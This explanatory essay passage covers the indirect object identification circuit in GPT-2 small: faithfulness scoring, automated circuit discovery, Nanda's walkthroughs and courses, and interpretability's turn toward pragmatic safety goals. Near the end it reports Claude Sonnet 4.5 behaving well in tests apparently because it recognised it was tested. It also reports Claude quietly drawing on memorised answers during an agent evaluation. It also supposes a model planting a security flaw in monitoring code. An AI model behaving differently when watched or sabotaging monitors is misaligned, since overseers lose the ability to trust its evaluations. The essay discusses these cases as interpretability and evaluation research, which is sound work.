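Miller and colleagues showed that the 87% depends heavily on choices that look like technical details. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, and kept the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This is the test that fits the original hypothesis best, and it means that the circuit typically separates the two names more than the model does. Other changes also moved the score:

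- Replacing averages with outputs from individual three-name sentences lowered it.
- Ignoring the circuit's word positions lowered it.
- Averaging over more reference sentences raised it. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.
- Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging, rather than dividing one average by another, raised it substantially.

The score also varied greatly between sentences, even with the method held fixed. It was higher when the giver's name came first, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The score is a ratio, so it can become extreme when the model's own logit difference is near zero, but it also varied widely among ordinary sentences. Errors in both directions can cancel out in the 87% average, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

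This means "87% faithful" can be interpreted only with a description of the test. It doesn't refute the circuit, since none of the changes shows that the named heads do something else. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda also says he is unsure whether he would use this ablation method.

One way to handle the differences between sentences is to trace a separate circuit for each, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does for IOI. The paper reports that the circuits vary substantially but cluster by sentence format. If so, a single circuit for the task is partly an average over several related ones.

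Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tried to standardise the measurement. They argue that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding all the parts that affect it. Let $f(C_k)$ be the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers with a fraction $k$ of the connections, on a scale where ablating everything gives 0. The benchmark has one score for each aim:

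$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) is good, while the ideal CMD (circuit-model distance) is 0. Leaving out the negative name movers can make a circuit perform better, which raises CPR, but it also makes the circuit less like the model, which moves CMD further from 0. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain the model's whole algorithm, so CMD is closer to their purpose.

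Mueller and colleagues also repeated the experiments on the position and token signals. When they matched whole heads to signals, the best match had heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 carrying position and head 8.10 carrying the name. Learned directions within the heads' outputs separated the signals better but still only roughly, with a typical error of about 1.5 in the predicted logits.

### Why one audit reports 79.7% accuracy

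*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of 300 IOI sentences right, and describes this as within the range in the original paper. But the original figure is 99.3%, and it measures how often the model rates the right name as more likely than the other name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and counted it as right only if its first word was the right name, so any other reasonable continuation counted as a failure.

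Mueller and colleagues scored their own sentences both ways. GPT-2 small got 92% when writing freely and 100% when choosing between the two names. Llama-3.1 8B, a far larger model, got 71% and 100%, so a lower score in free writing does not mean that a model cannot tell the two people apart.

Most of the remaining difference comes from one phrase, "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of the 45 audit sentences that had it as their object. Its accuracy on the rest was 92.5%, almost the same as in MIB. Perhaps the model failed because "the keys to" is usually followed by a place or a thing rather than a person.

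Moghadasi and Ghaderi found an internal feature, associated with cryptographic keys, that was much more active on the failures. But removing it didn't improve accuracy on the "keys" sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. With other random samples of sentences, overall accuracy was as high as 85.7%. The audit shows that the choice of object matters for free writing, but it is not evidence against the circuit, which concerns the choice between two names.

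### Automated circuit discovery

Finding the circuit by hand took many rounds of path patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search. Their method starts at the output, patches each incoming connection with its value on another sentence, keeps the connections that matter, and repeats the process for the components they come from. They preferred patching with values from another sentence to zero or mean ablation, arguing that zeros and averages take the model too far from values that would really occur.

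Testing every connection separately is slow, so later methods estimate the effects from gradients. If $a_u$ is a component's output on the original sentence, $a'_u$ its output on the other sentence, and $m$ the logit difference, the estimated effect of its connection to component $v$ is

$$(a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_v$ is the input to $v$. This needs only a few runs for all the connections together. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues found that it had a CMD of 0.03, nearly as good as the 0.02 from exact patching, while random circuits scored 0.75. The same method with mean ablation scored only 0.29, although the benchmark's own evaluation also patches from other sentences and so favours methods that do the same.

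A good score still doesn't guarantee the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method ranked its connections, with 1 as a perfect score. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, while the best gradient method scored 0.81. They suggest that exact patching may have scored poorly because it used fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time can misjudge the effect of changing several together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects were particularly successful.

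These methods identify which components matter but not what they do. Explaining a circuit still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents on this task.

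## The walkthrough as teaching material

A paper walkthrough is a recording in which a researcher reads through a paper aloud, explaining and judging it along the way. Viewers follow the paper's own order and hear which passages the speaker finds confusing, doubtful or safe to skip. By contrast, a lecturer would usually reorganise the material, and a written summary mostly gives conclusions. Nanda also records himself doing live research. In the recording he posted just before the IOI video, he investigates whether a transformer can re-derive information about word positions. These recordings have no finished result to explain, so viewers mainly learn how a researcher explores.

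His first walkthrough covered *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the 2021 Anthropic paper he had co-written. He thought it was the coolest paper he had worked on, but also long, dense and at times confusing. He read through it, commenting on which parts people under-appreciated, which were a waste of time and which he expected to replicate. He recorded the three-hour monologue in one take, without preparation. He said he could make such recordings in the evenings, when he was low on energy. Making one was far easier than writing a paper, though he worried that it might be useless if it wasn't clear enough.

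Comments on that first recording were warm but specific about its faults. One viewer, who had tried to read the paper before with little success, now felt they understood its overall results. It helped them most to hear which parts of the mathematics mattered and which, like the tensor products, did not. Another expected to need a second viewing, had most trouble with the section on induction heads, and asked for better written mathematics and links to the other papers mentioned. One commenter on the IOI video called it "Fun, informative, definitely rambling." A few volunteered comments aren't enough to tell whether watching teaches more than spending the same hours on the paper.

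Nanda was satisfied enough with the IOI video to make another, *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, with Charles Frye of Full-Stack Deep Learning. In the accompanying post, Nanda urged other researchers to make walkthroughs because the "effort to usefulness ratio is way better than writing papers". His claim is plausible for explaining existing results, which is all a walkthrough is meant to do.

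Nanda had not written the IOI paper, but its authors were present, so he could ask them about it. Authors can describe choices and failed attempts that a paper leaves out, and they can share early results, as Conmy did with his remark about backup heads in GPT-Neo. However, a host may criticise guests' work less freely than his own. Nanda told viewers that parts of *A Mathematical Framework*, which he co-wrote, were a waste of time.

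### What came with the video

Nanda linked to material that let viewers try the work themselves. The most important was EasyTransformer (which he later renamed TransformerLens), his library for recording and changing a language model's internal activations. The code for the paper's experiments is in a repository called *Easy-Transformer*, where the researchers describe it as a "one-time code drop" and recommend TransformerLens to anyone interested in the field.

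There is also a notebook by the authors, which gives an overview of the paper's key experiments, and one by Nanda, which shows what a first exploration of any such task could look like. Nanda's is now TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, which readers can run in a browser. It is useful because papers rarely show how their authors began.

For the list of open questions, Nanda suggested other behaviours to study, such as completing three-letter acronyms, turning names into email addresses, detecting sentiment, counting objects in a sentence and recalling people's contact details. Variengien and Conmy added questions about the IOI circuit itself. Variengien graded some of his by difficulty and by how much of the paper a newcomer would need to know. He thought it would be hard to explain the S-inhibition heads' attention on sentences that repeat both names, but "quite tractable" to work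 out from the weights how head 4.11 attends to the previous word, because its attention pattern is so regular.

Researchers Nanda supervised later got results on at least one of his suggestions, although not necessarily because of the list. They found a direction in models' activations that tracks sentiment across a range of tasks, as he reports in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. Other suggestions were harder than they looked. Recalling phone numbers and a harder version of the email task reappear in *Circuits In The Wild*, a table of open problems, both with difficulty grade C, while Nanda advised beginners to start with an A or a B.

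Finally, he invited viewers to apply to REMIX, a Redwood programme for people who wanted to contribute to this kind of research. Applications closed on 13 November, six days after he posted the video.

### From watching to replicating

In December 2022 Nanda published a study guide for newcomers, in which he recommended watching his walkthroughs, including the IOI one, before reading the papers in depth. Watching was a small part of the plan, and he wanted learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models.

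In the guide, learners start with general machine learning, then write their own version of GPT-2 without copying, work through a TransformerLens tutorial, and read Nanda's explainer of the field's concepts. His very uncertain estimates for these steps add up to between 35 and 100 hours. Learners choose a paper only after these steps, then replicate its claims as they read and ask which results look cherry-picked and where the techniques might break.

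Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists the IOI circuit as well understood, along with induction circuits and curve circuits, which detect curves in an image model. Those are probably the other two examples he had in mind when he called IOI "maybe the third" in the video's post.

ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, turned the circuit into a set of coding exercises. Callum McDougall, who later led the copy suppression study, started from Nanda's notebook and replicated the paper's main results, mostly in one intense weekend. He spent much of the coding time on variants of path patching, which he combined to reproduce the paper's minimality results. He then turned the replication into exercises, beginning with the simplest form of path patching, from one component directly to the end of the residual stream. He wrote hints based on the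 places where he had got stuck.

The study page *The IOI circuit & activation patching* shows how a group might use this material. Its core session covers the task setup, the attribution of logits to components, and activation patching. Path patching and the full replication are optional extras. Students patch activations from a normal sentence into a corrupted one and plot where the right answer recovers. They should see an effect at the second mention of the giver in early layers, then a jump to the final word around layers 7 and 8. They also learn to separate two experiments that are easy to confuse:

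- Restoring an activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the behaviour.
- Corrupting an activation in a normal run tests whether the behaviour needs it.

These conclusions hold only for this comparison. The corrupted sentence in this exercise swaps the names so that the right answer flips, but it still repeats a name, so a component that detects only that some name is repeated would look irrelevant. The paper's comparison sentences can reveal such a component because they use three different names.

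The page reverses the order Nanda had suggested. Students do the experiments first and can then read the paper "as a report on experiments you have run". ARENA encourages students to watch the video as further material, for its account of why the authors chose the task and how they found the circuit. This order seems better for someone who can already code, because they would have their own results to compare with what the authors say.

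Northeastern University's *Week 8* page also uses the circuit as the main case study in a class on circuits, and assigns the paper as required reading. One of its examples is misleading, because it says that earlier heads get the name movers to attend to the right name by changing the name movers' keys, whereas the circuit works mainly through their queries. Students are likely to notice the difference if they replicate that step, but may miss it if they only read the page.

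### How Nanda's advice changed

In a reading list he first published in October 2022, Nanda called the IOI paper the most detailed account of a circuit he knew of. He recommended it for showing that researchers can easily trick themselves but can also fix such mistakes.

In his updated 2024 list, Nanda said he had got "a ton of value" from replicating the circuit and thinking through the techniques, and he considered a concrete example of this kind very useful, but he was less sure that the paper was worth reading closely. He thought the authors had optimised it for acceptance at ICLR, and some of its material, such as circuit completeness, did not interest him much. He preferred a coding tutorial, and pointed readers to later papers for the negative and backup heads.

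He also saw little value in more manual work of this kind on small models. Work on such circuits had been very popular in 2023 but had since fallen somewhat out of fashion. He remained enthusiastic about work on larger models, real-world tasks, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, and about automation, especially automating the work of interpreting a circuit's parts.

His summary contains a slip that affects the advice. He writes that "Interpretability in the Wild" ablated the circuit's edges and that he might prefer to patch nodes, but the paper did ablate nodes. This choice affects the faithfulness score, so it is one of the details worth reading closely in the paper. Completeness is another, because the circuit did worst on that test.

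In his September 2025 guide, Nanda recommends less reading. He advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, before working up to full projects. He now uses the IOI paper as his example of a past fad, circuit analysis by intervening on model components, though he still considers the approach worth learning about. His main complaint is that researchers who had found a circuit had no obvious next step. Attention heads often do several jobs, the full explanation was usually messier than the first one, and the tools to investigate further did not exist. Finding another circuit is therefore no longer enough for a good paper, unless it reveals something less obvious about the model.

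Much of the practical training remains. Learners should be able to code activation patching themselves on a simple model such as GPT-2 small. Nanda recommends ARENA's chapter on causal interventions, which is built around IOI. He also still recommends his paper walkthroughs, and his live research recordings as a guide to how quickly exploration should move.

The largest change is the role of language models. Nanda advises learners to give a model the paper, ask for a summary and question it about anything unclear. They should then explain the paper back in their own words and ask for criticism. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests saying that someone else wrote the explanation. Learners can check important claims with a second model, or ask for supporting quotations and check those, although he admits he often doesn't bother. He still wants people to read at least one paper carefully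 and in full, with the chat open beside it. In coding exercises such as ARENA's, he thinks the model should act only as a tutor.

Language models can now do part of what walkthroughs were for. In 2022 Nanda spent three hours talking through *A Mathematical Framework*, and in 2025 he suggested giving the same paper to a language model and having it write exercises. Unlike a recording, a model can answer a particular reader's questions. But it cannot report what the authors tried and left out unless someone has written it down, so a walkthrough with authors probably keeps more of its value than a solo one.

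### Would the method scale to deception?

The IOI circuit drew interest partly because people hoped that researchers might one day inspect a powerful model's internals and tell whether it was deceiving them. In the video's comments, Nanda and a viewer disagreed about how far the circuit supported this hope.

The viewer expected this sort of analysis to succeed even if nobody could detect deception, and agreed with the paper's authors, who had apparently been more cautious than Nanda. The viewer also thought that, for complicated questions, describing a mechanism in detail would not be the same as making it understandable to people. Useful methods might identify an abstract property of a model without explaining every step.

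Nanda agreed that the evidence so far fitted both possibilities equally well: that the approach would scale to deception, or that it would work on easy problems and fail on hard ones. He nevertheless took the circuit as evidence that the approach would work really well. This sounds contradictory, but it need not be if there is a third possibility, that reverse engineering rarely works at all. The numbers below are invented to show the logic:

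| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of a success like IOI | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on deception too | 20% | 80% | 29% |
| Works only on easier problems | 40% | 80% | 57% |
| Rarely works at all | 40% | 20% | 14% |

The first possibility becomes more likely but is still exactly half as likely as the second. So Nanda could be right to feel encouraged even if the viewer is also right that the circuit is no evidence about which of the first two is true.

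The viewer also argued that most of this updating should have happened long before, when neuroscientists worked out how toads detect prey. Someone who already gave the third possibility only 10%, and kept the other two in the same proportion, would raise the first from 30% to just 32%. Nanda doubted that people can learn much about artificial networks from specific results about animal brains. The viewer accepted that the analogy was weak, and relied more on a general sense that science tends to find something in systems like these.

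Nanda asked what evidence would change the viewer's mind. The answer involved ROME, a method for changing a fact stored in a model by editing one of its MLP layers. The viewer would be impressed if researchers extended ROME to larger parts of the network, using more data, and could then understand the result mechanistically, with effort that grew more slowly than the range of examples explained. If every new example remained as hard to understand as the last, that would count against Nanda's hope. Nanda did not name a result that would change his own mind.

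Later evidence is mixed. Nanda's 2024 list includes a DeepMind study that applied IOI-style analysis to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model to learn how, once it has the answer to a multiple-choice question, it selects the matching letter. The work was slow and painful. The method still basically worked on this much larger model, but only for a fairly simple part of the task. Nanda and colleagues also tried to understand how MLP layers store facts, which is close to the viewer's test, and by his own account they failed.

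### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

By September 2025 Nanda thought that completely reverse engineering a model was "basically doomed". He had come to expect models to have some understandable high-level structure and a very long tail of minor heuristics. Researchers can ignore the tail for many practical purposes, but not if they want a guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself a "big convert to probes", simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. He wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

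He set out the new approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from early December 2025. His first example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers addressed this without needing a circuit. They took the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from recognising that it was in a test, which made the evaluations informative again.

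The second example was his own team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. He felt he learned little while the team was only trying to improve its measures of how well the technique broke a model down. The team made progress when it asked what the technique could do. Autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

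Nanda proposes starting with a goal that matters for safety, then finding a proxy task, something measurable on current models that stands in for the goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but his team aims to check after about two weeks whether the work has produced anything true and useful. He now considers full reverse engineering to rule out deception too narrow an aim. In a more realistic case, someone catches a model putting a security flaw into monitoring code, and interpretability researchers could then investigate whether the model was confused or did it deliberately.

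This is a large retreat from the hope he defended under the video. Still, some of what students learn from IOI applies. When they patch activations between IOI sentences, they practise choosing prompts that differ in one respect, and the Claude example also compares a model's activations on such prompts.

### When language models already know the answer

Students can check their results against a well-known circuit, but such a circuit is less suitable for testing an AI system that has read the paper. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found this problem with an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave the agent the components of a known circuit and 20 example prompts. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and described the component's role. Claude then grouped components with similar roles,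 and GPT-5 judged how well the descriptions matched the published ones.

They used six published analyses, including the one of IOI in GPT-2 small. Another covered acronyms, the first suggestion on the list Nanda had posted with the video. Other researchers had since found a circuit for that task in the same model. The agent's explanations were competitive with the human ones, though they seldom matched them completely. The agent did about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go.

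The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run anything. In the answer they published, Claude named all 16 name mover, S-inhibition, duplicate token, previous token and induction heads and put each in the right class, but it wrongly added heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token class. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the paper's terminology. Its reconstructions also contained errors, which someone might have taken as a sign of independent work.

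To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

An agent that only recited the paper would do equally well at any $\alpha$. Both systems did much worse once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so they were using the evidence. Below that level they lost little accuracy, either because memory filled the gaps or because the original pattern was still visible through the noise. Even so, an agent could still use weak evidence to confirm an answer it already remembers.

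Even without the memorised tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism for at least one other task, and some of the published answers would still be doubtful. For example, earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, another small model, a previous token head for IOI. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time.

The researchers therefore tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They scored each grouping by whether heads were closer to others in their own group than to heads outside it, on a scale from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the human classes scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. This gives the human classes some independent support. The measure does not remove the memory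 problem, because an agent that recited those classes would also score well.

IOI is still a good exercise for people who do the experiments themselves, but a poor test of whether an AI agent can discover a mechanism. A fairer test needs a circuit that is not in the agent's training data. Similarly, students at Northeastern University study IOI, then look for a circuit that handles puns and have to decide whether the model has a compact one.
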